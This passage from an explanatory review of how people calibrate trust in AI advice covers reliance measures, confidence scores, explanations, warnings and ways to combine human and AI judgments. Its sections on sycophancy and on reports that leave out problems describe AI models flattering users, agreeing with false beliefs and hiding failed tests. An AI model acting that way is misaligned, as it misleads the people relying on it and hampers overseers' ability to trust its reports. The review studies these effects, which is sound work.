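The AI improves her score by 10, but she would do just as well by accepting everything it said. Even with perfect reliance, she would make 10 errors, because she and the AI are both wrong on those scans.

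She switches to the AI's answer on 18 scans, 14 times correctly and 4 times wrongly, so her final answers match the AI's on 88. A colleague with the same first answers could switch correctly all 18 times, which would give him a RAIR of 0.9, an RSR of 1 and a score of 88. Another could switch on all ten scans where only the first answer was right and on eight where only the AI was right, and score 68, which is worse than working alone. All three have the same agreement and switch fractions.

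To beat the AI, the radiologist must gain more by holding firm when it is wrong than she loses by failing to switch when it is right. Her score is 60 + 20·RAIR + 10·RSR, and the AI's is 60 + 20. She therefore beats it if

10·RSR > 20·(1 − RAIR)

Suppose a person judges a set of scans, sees an AI's answers and then gives her final answers. Only the AI is right on 20 scans, and only she is right at first on 10. Her relative AI reliance (RAIR) is the share of the 20 on which she switches to the AI's answer, and her relative self-reliance (RSR) is the share of the 10 on which she keeps her own. To beat the AI, she must gain more scans by keeping her correct answers than she loses by not switching. With a RAIR of 0.7 she loses 6 scans, so her RSR must be above 0.6. With a RAIR of 0.9 she loses 2, so an RSR above 0.2 is enough. With a RAIR of 0.5 or lower she loses at least 10, so she can't beat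 the AI even if she keeps every correct answer. The same comparison works for other counts. If she were more accurate than the AI, she would need to beat her own initial score instead, so she would have to gain more scans by switching correctly than she lost by switching wrongly.

The condition assumes that she doesn't change her answer when the AI agrees with her. It also takes the number of cases of each kind as given. A later section on combining judgments explains what determines those numbers.

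### Reading the two ratios together

A person who ignores the AI completely has an RSR of 1, so a high RSR is not in itself a sign of good judgment. In the hotel-review experiment, people who saw no highlighting had a RAIR of about 30% and an RSR of about 72%. When the AI was wrong, they therefore gave up a correct answer about 28% of the time, almost as often as they gave up a wrong answer when the AI was right. Schemmer and colleagues take the high RSR as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice, but people seem to have been reluctant to switch whether the AI was right or wrong.

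With highlighting, people gave up a wrong answer 39% of the time and a correct one 31% of the time. This wider gap suggests they were somewhat better at telling good advice from bad, but they still did not do significantly better than they did alone. Each person's ratios also rest on few cases. The AI was wrong on eight of the 16 reviews, and people were right on their own little more than half the time, so a typical participant's RSR depended on four or five reviews.

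The ratios can also move in opposite directions. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that explanations with examples raised RAIR compared with explanations that only pointed to features of the case, and lowered RSR compared with no explanation. Both effect sizes are uncertain (the range for RAIR is 0.3% to 32.9%), but this pattern is what we would expect if examples made the AI more persuasive whether or not it was right.

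Studies that report "over-reliance" may be measuring different things. Ten of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed use an older convention, in which anyone who ends up with the same wrong answer as the AI has over-relied on it, even if they gave that answer before they saw the advice. Schemmer and colleagues exclude people who had already given the wrong answer because the AI did not change their decision.

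Both ratios require people to answer before they see the advice, which may change how they behave. Committing to an answer can make people less willing to switch, and Schemmer and colleagues suspect that this lowered RAIR in their experiment. In many workplaces, people see the advice and the case together. If a radiologist sees the AI's marks as soon as she opens a scan, nobody knows what she would have answered without them, and RAIR and RSR measured in a laboratory may not match what she does in the clinic.

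### Missed and misled in a quiz tournament

*AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) measured both delegation and the use of advice in two trivia tournaments. Nine teams, with 23 experienced players in total, drafted AI teammates from a pool of 16. On some questions, any player or AI could buzz in, and a wrong answer shut out the whole team. Teams could mute an AI to stop it from buzzing. On the others, the people agreed on an answer, saw their two AIs' answers, explanations and confidence scores, and then gave a final answer.

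People were right on 42.8% of their first answers and 81.7% of their final ones. Gor and colleagues report the remaining errors as two rates. Teams missed 3.9% of their opportunities to adopt a correct AI answer, and AIs misled them into dropping a correct answer 1.7% of the time. Teams also adopted correct AI answers 94.4% of the time and kept their own correct answers 98.0% of the time. The matching success and error rates don't add up to 100%, so they presumably count different sets of cases. By either pair of rates, teams were more likely to miss good advice than to follow bad advice.

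Reporting the errors separately matters because they need different remedies. One strong team tended to miss good advice, while a weak team tended to accept bad advice. Telling both to trust the AI more would help the strong team and harm the weak one.

Even separate averages can fail to show where people go wrong. When one of the AIs agreed with a team's wrong answer, the team failed to adopt a correct answer from the other AI 64.5% of the time. In Lee and See's terms, this is poor resolution, because the teams trusted an answer more when it matched their own, even when that answer was wrong.

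Teams' decisions to mute an AI gave a separate measure of trust. One team muted its AI immediately after it buzzed in with "Willy Wonka", at 90% confidence, on a question whose answer was Christ. Gor and colleagues compared each decision to mute with what a team would have done if it had known in advance how the AI would perform. Of these decisions, 73% came too late, 18% too early, and 9% at the best time. The early ones came almost ten questions too soon on average. Teams could still see a muted AI's suggestions on the other kind of question, so they could distrust its judgment about when to answer and still use what it knew. An experiment with only one kind of question would not have separated trust in the AI's timing from trust in its knowledge.

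The players were motivated experts, whereas 20 of the 22 similar experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used novices. But the question writers deliberately chose questions on which people and AIs have different weaknesses, and the AIs used models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are well behind today's. The error rates are therefore a poor guide to how often a doctor using a current system would make mistakes.

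### What a perfectly rational person would do

RAIR and RSR judge people by whether their answers were right, which can be unfair. If the radiologist follows the AI on a scan where all the evidence favours it, and it turns out to be wrong, her RSR falls although she decided sensibly. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, instead compare people with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information and uses it perfectly. (Ziyang Guo, the lead author, is not the Guo of the formula for updating trust.)

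Suppose that of the 30 scans on which the radiologist and the AI disagree, 18 are clear and 12 are dense. The AI is right on 16 of the clear scans but only 4 of the dense ones, and nothing else about a scan indicates whether the radiologist or the AI is right. The ideal decision-maker would follow the AI on every clear scan and the radiologist on every dense one, getting 16 + 8 = 24 right. Adding the 60 scans that both read correctly gives a benchmark of 84. This is lower than the 90 for perfect reliance because nobody could have foreseen the other six errors.

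The baseline is the score from always following whichever of the two is better overall, which here is the AI, with 80. Choosing between them case by case could add at most 4 scans, the difference between the benchmark and the baseline.

Guo and colleagues then split a person's shortfall from the benchmark into two parts. Reliance loss comes from following the AI too often or too rarely. It is the gap between the benchmark and the best score anyone could get while following the AI exactly as often as she does. Discrimination loss comes from following the AI on the wrong cases, and is the gap between that best score and her own. They express both losses as a share of the possible gain.

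The radiologist with a RAIR of 0.7 and an RSR of 0.6 switches on 18 of the 30 scans, as often as the ideal decision-maker, so her reliance loss is zero. But she scores 80 instead of the ideal 84, so her discrimination loss is 4/4, or 100%. A colleague also scores 80 but switches on 24 scans. The best possible score with that many switches is 82, because six of them must be on dense scans, where the AI is usually wrong. Half of the colleague's shortfall therefore comes from switching too often and half from choosing the wrong scans.

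Advice to trust the AI less might help the colleague, but not the radiologist, who needs to learn that the AI is weak on dense scans.

The framework also resolves a contradiction in how researchers describe their results. When a person working with an AI does better than she would alone but worse than the AI, she appears to under-rely on it, since she would have done better by always following it. But researchers who look at individual errors often find that most came from accepting wrong advice, which they call over-reliance. Guo and colleagues define over-reliance as following the AI more often than the ideal decision-maker would, so accepting a wrong recommendation is not by itself over-reliance. When they reanalysed three well-known experiments, they found sources of loss in each that the original researchers had not identified.

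The method also weights errors by their consequences. A missed tumour can count for more than an unnecessary recall, and a person who follows the AI too often is not penalized if her own judgment is no better than the AI's. But researchers must know what the person would have answered alone, and the ideal decision-maker can choose only between her answer and the AI's. In the quiz tournament, teams found the right answer in 5.5% of the cases where neither they nor their AIs had it at first. Neither this method nor Schemmer and colleagues' ratios would capture that improvement.

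### Did participants have enough information?

A person can do as well as the ideal decision-maker only if she has the information to work out the best choice. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* (Hullman, Kale and Hartline, 2024) argues that many experiments do not provide it. Participants need to know how likely each outcome is, how the information on the screen relates to those outcomes, and how the researchers will score their choices. Someone who takes an umbrella because the forecast gives a high chance of rain has not made a mistake if the day turns out dry. If she doesn't know whether the researchers count getting wet as worse than carrying an umbrella unnecessarily, they can't say what she should have done.

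Hullman and colleagues examined 46 recent studies of AI-assisted decisions. Researchers concluded in 39 of them that people's decisions were flawed, but only 10 of those 39 studies gave participants enough information to support that conclusion. The other 29 may accurately describe what people did, but they can't establish that people were biased, because a perfectly rational participant might have done the same.

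The hotel-review experiment illustrates the difficulty. Schemmer and colleagues told participants how they would earn a bonus, but not how accurate the AI was, and gave them feedback on only two practice reviews. The AI was right on 86% of reviews in general, but the researchers had picked reviews so that it was right on exactly half, in order to study how people respond to errors. A participant who had learned the 86% figure and followed the AI accordingly would have appeared to over-rely on it.

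This is a reason not to treat a RAIR of 30% as evidence that people undertrust AI. The comparison between people who saw highlighting and people who didn't still has some value, since both groups faced the same reviews.

### Calibration and appropriate reliance are different things

Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, criticize researchers for measuring trust calibration and appropriate reliance in largely the same way, even though the two concepts are distinct. Typically, a researcher changes how good the AI is, records how often people follow it, and describes the result as a finding about one concept or the other.

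A radiologist with a low RSR may overtrust the AI, doubt her own reading, or be too tired to override it, and only overtrust is a calibration problem. To tell these apart, a researcher would have to ask her how often she thinks she and the AI are each right on that kind of scan, and compare her answers with the records.

Benk and Sokol also doubt that calibration is the right goal for many decisions. They imagine a hiker who reaches a fork in the trail in fog, with a storm approaching. An AI correctly tells her that the left path is shorter. She takes it, finds no shelter from the rain, slips and injures her head. Her trust matched the AI's accuracy, but path length was not what mattered. She might have done better to wait, turn back or ask a more experienced hiker.

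Benk and Sokol borrow a distinction from decision theory between small-world problems, in which the options and possible consequences are known, and large-world problems, in which they are not. Calibration needs a right answer to compare the advice with, and a large-world problem may not have one. Benk and Sokol raise the same objection to Guo and colleagues' framework, which they think works only once someone has settled what the decision is about. They also think that Hullman and colleagues' standard for experiments would exclude the decisions that matter most.

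Benk and Sokol offer no replacement for the measures they criticise. They would judge a decision by how well the person framed it and chose a strategy, but they concede that most people would find it absurd to call the hiker's choice a success after her injury. Their argument is more useful for deciding where RAIR, RSR and the benchmark apply. These measures suit questions with a correct answer, such as whether a patch on a mammogram is cancer, even if finding the answer takes a biopsy. The AI's accuracy on tumours is not enough to decide whether to recall a frail patient of 88, because that also depends on what she wants, and she may not want treatment whatever the biopsy finds.

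## How an AI's words and displays change people's trust

A radiologist whose trust matches her AI's average accuracy still has to decide which of its marks to accept. To do that, she needs a signal that differs between the scans the AI reads correctly and the ones it gets wrong. That signal might be a confidence score, an explanation, a warning about dense tissue, or the wording of a written report. All of these can change people's trust, but a signal that changes it equally for right and wrong answers does not improve the resolution of that trust.

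### Confidence scores

A confidence score is a number that gives the estimated probability that the AI's answer is right. If the radiologist sees 95% beside one mark and 60% beside another, she can accept the first and look harder at the second. This helps only if the scores are themselves accurate. Researchers often check them with the expected calibration error (ECE). They group answers into bins by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more answers:

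ECE = sum over bins of (answers in bin / all answers) × |confidence − accuracy|

Suppose an AI shows 90% confidence on 50 scans and reads 40 of them correctly, then shows 60% confidence on another 50 and reads 35 correctly. Its average confidence and its accuracy are both 75%. But confidence and accuracy differ by 10 points in each group, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.10. A radiologist who took the confidence scores at face value would overtrust the AI on the first group and undertrust it on the second.

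An AI that showed 75% on every scan would have an ECE of zero here but would not help her choose between scans. So researchers also report the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

Well-calibrated confidence scores can help a lot. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), Bansal and colleagues asked crowdworkers, about 100 in each condition, to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or to answer law-school admission questions. They chose an AI about as accurate as the workers. Its raw scores on the reviews were badly calibrated, so the researchers corrected them before showing them. The AI was right on 24 of the 25 beer reviews with the highest scores and 18 of the other 25. Workers who saw its recommendation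 and score judged 89% of the beer reviews correctly, while the AI alone managed 84% and unaided workers 82%. On the other two tasks, workers who saw the score also did better than the AI alone or unaided workers.

Some workers used the confidence score as a rule for when to accept the AI's answer. One wrote of the AI, named Marvin, "If Marvin was above 85% confidence, I took his word for it." That rule is reasonable as long as the scores are calibrated. If they run 10 points too high, the same rule accepts answers that are right only 75% of the time, and nothing on the screen warns the user.

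Moore (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, found that commercially available models are overconfident on average. They are more overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on the easiest ones, so their confidence varies less than their accuracy does. A user can't fix this by subtracting the same amount from every confidence score, because the scores for the easiest questions are already too low. Models that reason before answering gave more nuanced confidence estimates.

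### Hedges and longer answers

Most chatbots don't show a confidence score, so people judge an answer by its wording. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how well this works in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. They showed each of 301 Americans 40 answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or a version of GPT-4o, and asked them to estimate the probability that each answer was right. They also extracted the probability that the model assigned to each answer, which users don't normally see.

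The models' internal probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with AUCs between 0.75 and 0.78. People who read the models' ordinary explanations did not do much better than guessing, with AUCs between 0.59 and 0.60. On the multiple-choice questions, they also overestimated the models' accuracy. This may be partly because Steyvers and colleagues picked questions that covered the whole range of model confidence. The models got only 50% to 63% of them right, so people who expected the accuracy they were used to would have guessed too high. Today's models are also much more accurate than the ones tested, so the size of the overestimate is a poor guide to current use.

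In a second experiment, explanations opened with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and people's confidence rose at each step. People also trusted long explanations more than short ones, and short ones more than a bare hedge and answer, but the extra text didn't help them distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for the bare hedge and answer.

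Steyvers and colleagues then simulated a model whose hedges matched its internal confidence by keeping only the ratings where the two agreed. In those ratings, people's estimates were better calibrated and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. But no participant used a model that hedged this consistently, and someone who did might come to rely on its hedges or stop noticing them.

Better-calibrated trust did not lead to better answers, even in the simulation. On the multiple-choice questions, people agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they disagreed, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. A hedge can make people doubt an answer, but these participants had no better answer to give, whereas a radiologist who doubts an answer can order another image.

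### Explanations

An explanation should let a person check the reasons for an answer. If the AI highlights a scratch on the image as the sign of a tumour, the radiologist can reject the mark even though the score beside it is high.

Bansal and colleagues tested whether people decide more accurately when they see an explanation as well as a score. Some workers also saw the words that had most influenced the AI's answer, or a short argument for it. This did not significantly improve their accuracy, which on beer reviews was 88% with this kind of explanation and 89% with the score alone. On beer reviews and law questions, explanations improved people's decisions when the AI was right and worsened them when it was wrong. This is what we would expect if people accepted the AI's answer more often in both cases.

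The likely reason is that this kind of explanation supports whatever answer the AI has given. A negative review usually contains a pleasant sentence, and if the AI wrongly calls the review positive, it will highlight that sentence. Someone who reads only the highlighted part may miss the complaint at the end.

Bansal and colleagues tried to counter this by also showing the case for the second most likely answer, but only when the AI's confidence was low. People then agreed with the AI less on those cases, but their accuracy did not improve significantly. This may be because the AI was still right on 18 of the 25 reviews in the low-confidence half. A person who became warier there would reject more right answers than wrong ones, so she would gain only if she could tell which seven were wrong. Explanations written by a person instead of the software did no better, although on beer reviews 70%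 of workers found the AI useful with them, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence score.

Explanations don't always encourage overreliance. On the book reviews, when the AI was wrong, people who saw an explanation did 5% better than those who saw only the score. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could spot the AI's mistakes on these reviews unaided and, because they got feedback after every answer, learned to discount its advice. In the hotel-review experiment of Schemmer and colleagues, highlighting increased people's acceptance of correct advice somewhat more than their acceptance of wrong advice. The risk of overreliance therefore seems greatest when people can't judge the reasons themselves, which is often why they consult an AI. Many other experiments have compared decisions with and without explanations, and their pooled results belong with the evidence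 on performance.

### Telling people about limitations

Developers can also tell users in advance where a system fails. Ventura and colleagues tested this in their skin-lesion experiment by giving five groups different introductions to the AI. The first group saw no examples of its predictions, the second saw confident predictions, the third saw shaky ones, and the fourth saw one of each. The fifth group also saw one of each, and learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photo could change the AI's prediction a lot.

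The warning had a small and inconsistent effect. It changed people's ratings of individual predictions, compared with the group that saw no examples, but not their overall trust in the system once Ventura and colleagues accounted for how much people already trusted AI. The researchers also compared the ratings with six measures of the AI's performance. The warning had a significant effect on how closely people's trust matched three of the measures and how closely their accuracy estimates matched four. Whether people had seen good or bad examples made no difference.

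Ventura and colleagues conclude that the cases people saw mattered more than the introduction. The set of 15 lesions a person assessed explained about a third of the variation in the gap between her ratings and the AI's performance, while the introduction explained about 3%. But the AI was right more often in some sets than in others, so this gap would have varied between sets even if people had ignored the cases. The difference was much smaller for the ratings themselves, where the set explained 6% to 7% of the variation and the introduction added about 5%.

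A general warning may be weak because people can't tell which cases it applies to. For example, few people would notice that a photo of a mole is slightly too bright. More specific information seems to work better, according to *Mutually Adaptive Trust Calibration in Human-AI Teams* (de Visser, Momen and colleagues, 2023). The paper describes an experiment in which people supervised four drones that identified objects in images. They could check any image before accepting the drone's result. In one condition, one drone was right only 70% of the time and the other three were always right. People who knew the drones' accuracy checked the faulty one more than the others, while people who didn't know checked all four about equally often.

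But because of the faulty drone, they also checked the perfect ones more often, and trusted them less, than people who knew that all four drones were perfect. De Visser and colleagues call this a system-wide trust effect, and in Lee and See's terms it is a lack of functional specificity. People who received both the accuracy information and practice on realistic scenarios checked the drones most appropriately. A clinic that discovers a fault in one of its AI tools might therefore want to tell radiologists which tools are unaffected and have them practise with those too.

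### Warm and human-like language

The way an AI words an answer can also affect trust, although it usually has no bearing on whether the answer is right. Friendliness alone seems to have modest effects. In the first of three experiments in Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, people read the same advice either in the tone of a close friend or in a neutral, machine-like style. The friendly tone had small effects on how moral and sincere people thought the AI was, and did not detectably change what they concluded from the advice. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), an experiment with 407 people, tested warm language and answers tailored to the user's background. Neither affected reliance by changing trust. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about AI trusted its competence less but relied on it more.

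Warmth may do more harm by changing a model's answers. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, further trained five language models, including GPT-4o, on conversations with replies that were warmer in style but meant to keep the same content. On four sets of questions, including medical ones, the warm models' error rate was on average 7.43 percentage points higher than the originals'. The gap grew to 11 points when the user stated a false belief and 11.9 when the user sounded sad.

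The training process itself did not cause the extra errors. When the researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations in a cold style, the changes in error rates ranged from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall. The warm models also did about as well as the originals on standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest did worse on general knowledge. A hospital that chose a chatbot based on such tests would probably miss the problem. The experiment measured the models' errors, not people's trust in them. But if a friendly manner raises trust even slightly while accuracy falls, both changes will contribute to overtrust.

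### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is an AI's tendency to flatter its users and agree with them even when they are wrong. It makes calibration harder because people normally treat agreement as evidence that they are right. Suppose the radiologist is right on 70% of yes-or-no readings, the AI is right on 80%, and their errors are unrelated. They are both right on 0.7 × 0.8 = 56% of scans and both wrong on 0.3 × 0.2 = 6%, so when they agree, they are right 56 times out of 62, or about 90% of the time. Now suppose that she types in her opinion first and the AI always agrees with it. She is still right only 70% of the time, but if she has not noticed that the AI always agrees, she will be about 90% sure of each reading.

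People seem to trust an AI more when it takes their side. In the live-chat experiment by Cheng and colleagues, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat the user's behaviour as either justified or unjustified. According to the 2025 preprint of this research, people who talked to the approving version rated its reliability and competence 8% higher and its moral character 9% higher, and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again. They were also more convinced that they had been in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. In their comments, people were about as likely to call the approving version objective as the disapproving one.

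This experiment compared approval with disapproval, so it can't show whether flattery raised trust above its usual level or criticism lowered it. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) compared the default GPT-5.4-mini, with no added instructions, with three personas: one that put accuracy ahead of agreement, one that was mildly sycophantic, and one that was strongly sycophantic. In one test, where a simulated user repeatedly argued for a wrong answer, the accuracy-first persona still answered 81.9% of questions correctly, compared with 59.6% for the default and 8.7% for the strongly sycophantic persona.

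Naveed and Fain then had 200 people discuss policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of the personas, and 198 others get feedback on emails they had written. People rated the accuracy-first persona as less trustworthy than the default, and less respectful and satisfying than all the others. They did not rate the sycophantic personas significantly higher than the default, perhaps because the default was already fairly sycophantic. But each study had only about 50 people per persona, so it could easily have missed small differences.

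The results show that trust can be lowest for the most accurate model when people have only its manner to judge by. They don't show that people reject accuracy when they can see it, because participants never saw how the personas did on the accuracy test, and the policy questions had no correct answer. A company that tuned its model using user ratings would probably make it less accurate.

Sycophancy can also lead people to rely on an AI more often when they shouldn't, without increasing how much they rely on it overall. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), 24 people debugged machine-learning code with a more or less sycophantic chatbot. People brought misconceptions to both chatbots about equally often and relied on both about equally. But the more sycophantic one confirmed far more of their misconceptions, so people spent significantly more of their time relying on it when they shouldn't have.

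Warning people about sycophancy seems to change their trust more than their behaviour. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people discussed a personal conflict with an approving chatbot. Some saw a banner above the chat throughout, warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. The banner lowered trust slightly, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations, but did not reliably change how right people thought they had been or how willing they were to make amends. The data are still consistent with a drop of up to about 0.2 standard deviations in how right people felt, so a small benefit is possible. A banner that only identified the chatbot as an AI had no detectable effect on anything measured.

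Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues suggest that a label affects people's considered opinion of the chatbot, while sycophancy may work by making them feel understood. The labels did not change that feeling. This fits Lee and See's view that feeling influences trust more than analysis does. It also means that a clinic could lower its staff's trust in a flattering AI without improving their decisions.

### Reports that leave out problems

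When an AI works on a task for hours, its user often sees only the result and the AI's report. If the report leaves out a problem, such as a test the AI could not run, the user's trust rises just as it does when she overlooks an error.

Suppose an AI fails at 10 tasks out of 100 and reports 8 of the failures, and a new version fails just as often but reports only 4. A user who doesn't check the work herself will think the old version succeeds 92% of the time and the new one 96%. She will trust the new version more and may choose it, even though it is worse for her because it leaves more failures unreported. A team could avoid this by checking a random sample of finished tasks, including ones the AI reported no problems with, to learn how often the AI is right when it reports no problems.

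### Making people think first

Cognitive forcing means designing a system so that people have to think about a case before they can accept the AI's answer. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested three of these designs in an experiment with 199 people. One required people to decide before they saw the AI's advice, another made them wait for the advice, and the third showed it only if they asked. These designs reduced overreliance compared with showing the advice and an explanation.

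People gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most. The designs also helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than they helped others, so they may do least for those most inclined to accept an answer without checking it.

Requiring people to decide before seeing the AI's answer also takes time. If it adds 20 seconds to each of 120 daily scans, a radiologist loses 40 minutes a day. It can also reduce accuracy, because people who have committed to an answer may be slower to give it up when the AI is right. For example, a radiologist might disagree with her AI on 30 scans, with the AI right on 20 and her right on 10. If deciding first leads her to keep two more of her correct answers but also three more of her wrong ones, she makes one more error overall. This loss will usually be larger when the AI is much more accurate than she is, because she then has more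 good recommendations to miss. A clinic might therefore require a first reading only on cases where the AI is known to be weak.

### Signals that adapt to the person

A warning that helps someone who overtrusts an AI can harm someone who already undertrusts it. An adaptive signal instead appears only when a person seems to trust the AI too much or too little. Kazuo Okamura and Seiji Yamada tested such signals in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* (2020). In their experiment, 116 people inspected roads for potholes with a simulated drone. They could do each inspection themselves or leave it to an automatic system, which became less reliable in some weather. When their choices suggested poor calibration, the software displayed a cue to make them reconsider. Simple cues significantly improved calibration when people overtrusted the system.

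To work well, an adaptive signal needs estimates of the person's trust and of how well she and the AI would each do on the case at hand. Guo and Yang's formula could provide the first from the AI's record of successes and failures. De Visser and colleagues also describe a study in which electrodes on the scalp recorded different brain activity when people watched a reliable algorithm than when they watched an unreliable one. The second estimate is harder, because a system that could identify its own errors exactly would not need to warn anyone about them.

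De Visser and colleagues propose that people and machines should each calibrate their trust in the other. They note that most research tries either to make machines easier for people to understand or to help machines read people's intentions, whereas human partners do both at once and correct misunderstandings as they work. They define trust as continually "setting and updating a discrete interaction policy" towards another agent in risky situations. This is closer to what Lee and See would call reliance than to an attitude, but it also suits machines, which can have a policy without having feelings about their partners.

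In what De Visser and colleagues call passive calibration, partners predict each other's trustworthiness, assess the risk and adjust how they work together. For example, a radiologist might learn to double-check an AI's marks on dense tissue. The AI might calculate from past results that she tends to miss small calcium deposits late in the day, and ask for a second reading of those scans. In active calibration, one partner deliberately tries to influence how the other's trust develops, for instance by pointing out its own weaknesses.

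Mutual calibration is difficult because each partner's behaviour changes in response to the other's, so the record that each relies on goes out of date. Once the AI starts asking for second readings in the evening, the radiologist may take less care over her first reading, and the AI's estimate of her accuracy will be wrong. Active calibration can also be misused, and de Visser and colleagues' model allows for a partner who hampers the other's calibration. A system that can detect falling trust could respond by disclosing the fault that caused it, or by becoming more flattering. De Visser and colleagues have tested parts of the proposal, such as the accuracy feedback for the drones, but their drone experiment adjusted only the people's trust and did not have the drones adapt to their supervisors.

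## How human and AI judgments can combine to beat either alone

Even perfectly calibrated trust helps a person only if the AI is right in some cases where she is wrong. Researchers study when a person and an AI can gain from combining their judgments, how much they can gain, and what prevents it.

### Why two imperfect judges can beat the better one

Suppose again that the radiologist reads 70 of 100 scans correctly on her own and the AI reads 80. These figures don't determine how many scans both misread. If the AI errs only on scans she also misreads, both are wrong on 20, and someone who always picked the correct reading when there was one would score 80. If the two never err on the same scan, that person would score 100. If their errors are unrelated, both would misread 0.3 × 0.2 = 6% of the scans, and that person would score 94.

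Making different errors from the AI helps her beat it only if she can also tell whose reading to accept when they disagree. If their errors are unrelated, they disagree on 38 scans, and the AI is right on 24 of them. If nothing sets one disagreement apart from another, her best policy is to accept the AI's reading on all 38, which gives her a score of 80, the same as the AI alone.

A radiologist working with an AI can do better than either would alone if her accuracy varies between scans in a way she can recognise. Suppose half the scans are dense, and she reads 90% of the clear ones correctly but only 50% of the dense ones, while the AI reads 80% of both. If she keeps her own reading on clear scans and accepts the AI's on dense ones, she gets 85% right, compared with 70% on her own and 80% for the AI.

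### Unequal information and unequal capability

Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues (2024), in *Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration*, give two reasons why a person and an AI make different errors. The first is information asymmetry, where one has facts that the other lacks. In the classic example, from the psychologist Paul Meehl, a formula may predict that a man will go to the cinema tonight, but someone who knows he has just broken his leg would expect him not to go. The second is capability asymmetry, where they draw different conclusions from the same facts. For instance, people can learn a concept from a few examples, while an AI can pick up variations in data too small for people to notice.

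Hemmer and colleagues also measure how much of its potential a pair uses. In their example of 25 decisions, the AI gets 13 wrong, the person gets 15 wrong, and 5 of these errors are on the same cases. Always choosing the better answer would remove 8 of the AI's 13 errors. The pair can fix the other 5 only by reaching an answer that neither had alone. The pair makes 9 errors, because it fixes 3 of the 8 and 3 of the 5 but gets 2 cases wrong that the AI alone had right.

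In a test of information asymmetry, 101 participants estimated the prices of 15 American houses. An AI had learned to predict prices from the street, city, size and number of rooms, but its data included no photographs. Half of the participants saw those facts and a photograph of each house. Everyone made an estimate, saw the AI's, and then gave a final estimate.

| Average error | Without photographs | With photographs |
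|---|---|---|
| Person alone | $251,282 | $200,510 |
| AI alone | $163,080 | $163,080 |
| Person with AI | $160,095 | $148,009 |

People with photographs beat the AI by about 9%, while people without them beat it by a small margin that could be due to chance. Those with photographs achieved 45% of the improvement available from choosing the better estimate, compared with 34% for those without. But both groups made some of the AI's good estimates worse, which added roughly $12,000 to their average error.

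Two wrong price estimates can average out to a nearly correct one, unlike two wrong answers to a yes-or-no question. If a house costs $560,000 and the estimates are $500,000 and $640,000, their average is off by only $10,000.

In the test of capability asymmetry, people sorted noisy photographs into 16 categories, such as dog or oven. Two groups each worked with an AI that misclassified 4 of the 15 images. One AI was an ordinary image classifier. Hemmer and colleagues had trained the other partly on people's answers, so that it would learn to classify images that people find hard. People alone got about 30% of the images wrong. With the ordinary AI they got 24.7% wrong, and with the one trained partly on people's answers they got 14.6% wrong. But the researchers had picked the 15 images so that the two AIs were equally accurate and erred on different images. The experiment therefore shows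 that people can use an AI whose strengths differ from theirs, but not how common such AIs are.

### Combining two probabilities

In those experiments people combined the judgments as they saw fit. Probability theory gives the best possible combination if we know how the two judgments relate. Suppose the radiologist thinks it 70% likely that a patch is a tumour, and the AI's estimate is 80%. Suppose also that the patch was equally likely to be a tumour or not before anyone looked (even prior odds), and that her evidence and the AI's are independent, meaning that once we know whether the patch is a tumour, learning her evidence wouldn't help us predict the AI's.

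The odds of an answer are the probability that it is right divided by the probability that it is wrong. Hers are 7 to 3 and the AI's are 4 to 1. With even prior odds and independent evidence, we multiply them:

7/3 × 4/1 = 28/3, which is a probability of 28/31, or 90%

If she instead thinks it 70% likely that the patch is harmless, her odds of a tumour are 3 to 7:

3/7 × 4/1 = 12/7, which is a probability of 12/19, or 63%

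Many researchers work with log-odds, the logarithms of the odds, so that they can add instead of multiplying. The radiologist's 70% becomes 0.85 and the AI's 80% becomes 1.39. If they agree, the total is 0.85 + 1.39 = 2.24. If they disagree, it is 1.39 − 0.85 = 0.54 in the AI's favour.

Two independent pieces of evidence can be far more informative together than either is alone. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. If only one of them has examined a patient, a flag means a 6.5% chance of disease. If both flag the patient, the chance is 83%. A doctor who treats patients only when disease is more likely than not would therefore treat after two flags but not after one.

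If the radiologist and the AI drew on the same evidence, 90% is too high. When the AI's 80% already takes into account everything she noticed, her agreement adds nothing and the probability is still 80%. By relying on the 90% figure, she would expect to be wrong on one such patch in ten but would be wrong on two, and she might skip a further test. The same mistake can also change her answer when the AI disagrees with her. If she is 85% sure that the patch is harmless, she will keep her own view, though she should accept the AI's, which is based on her evidence and more.

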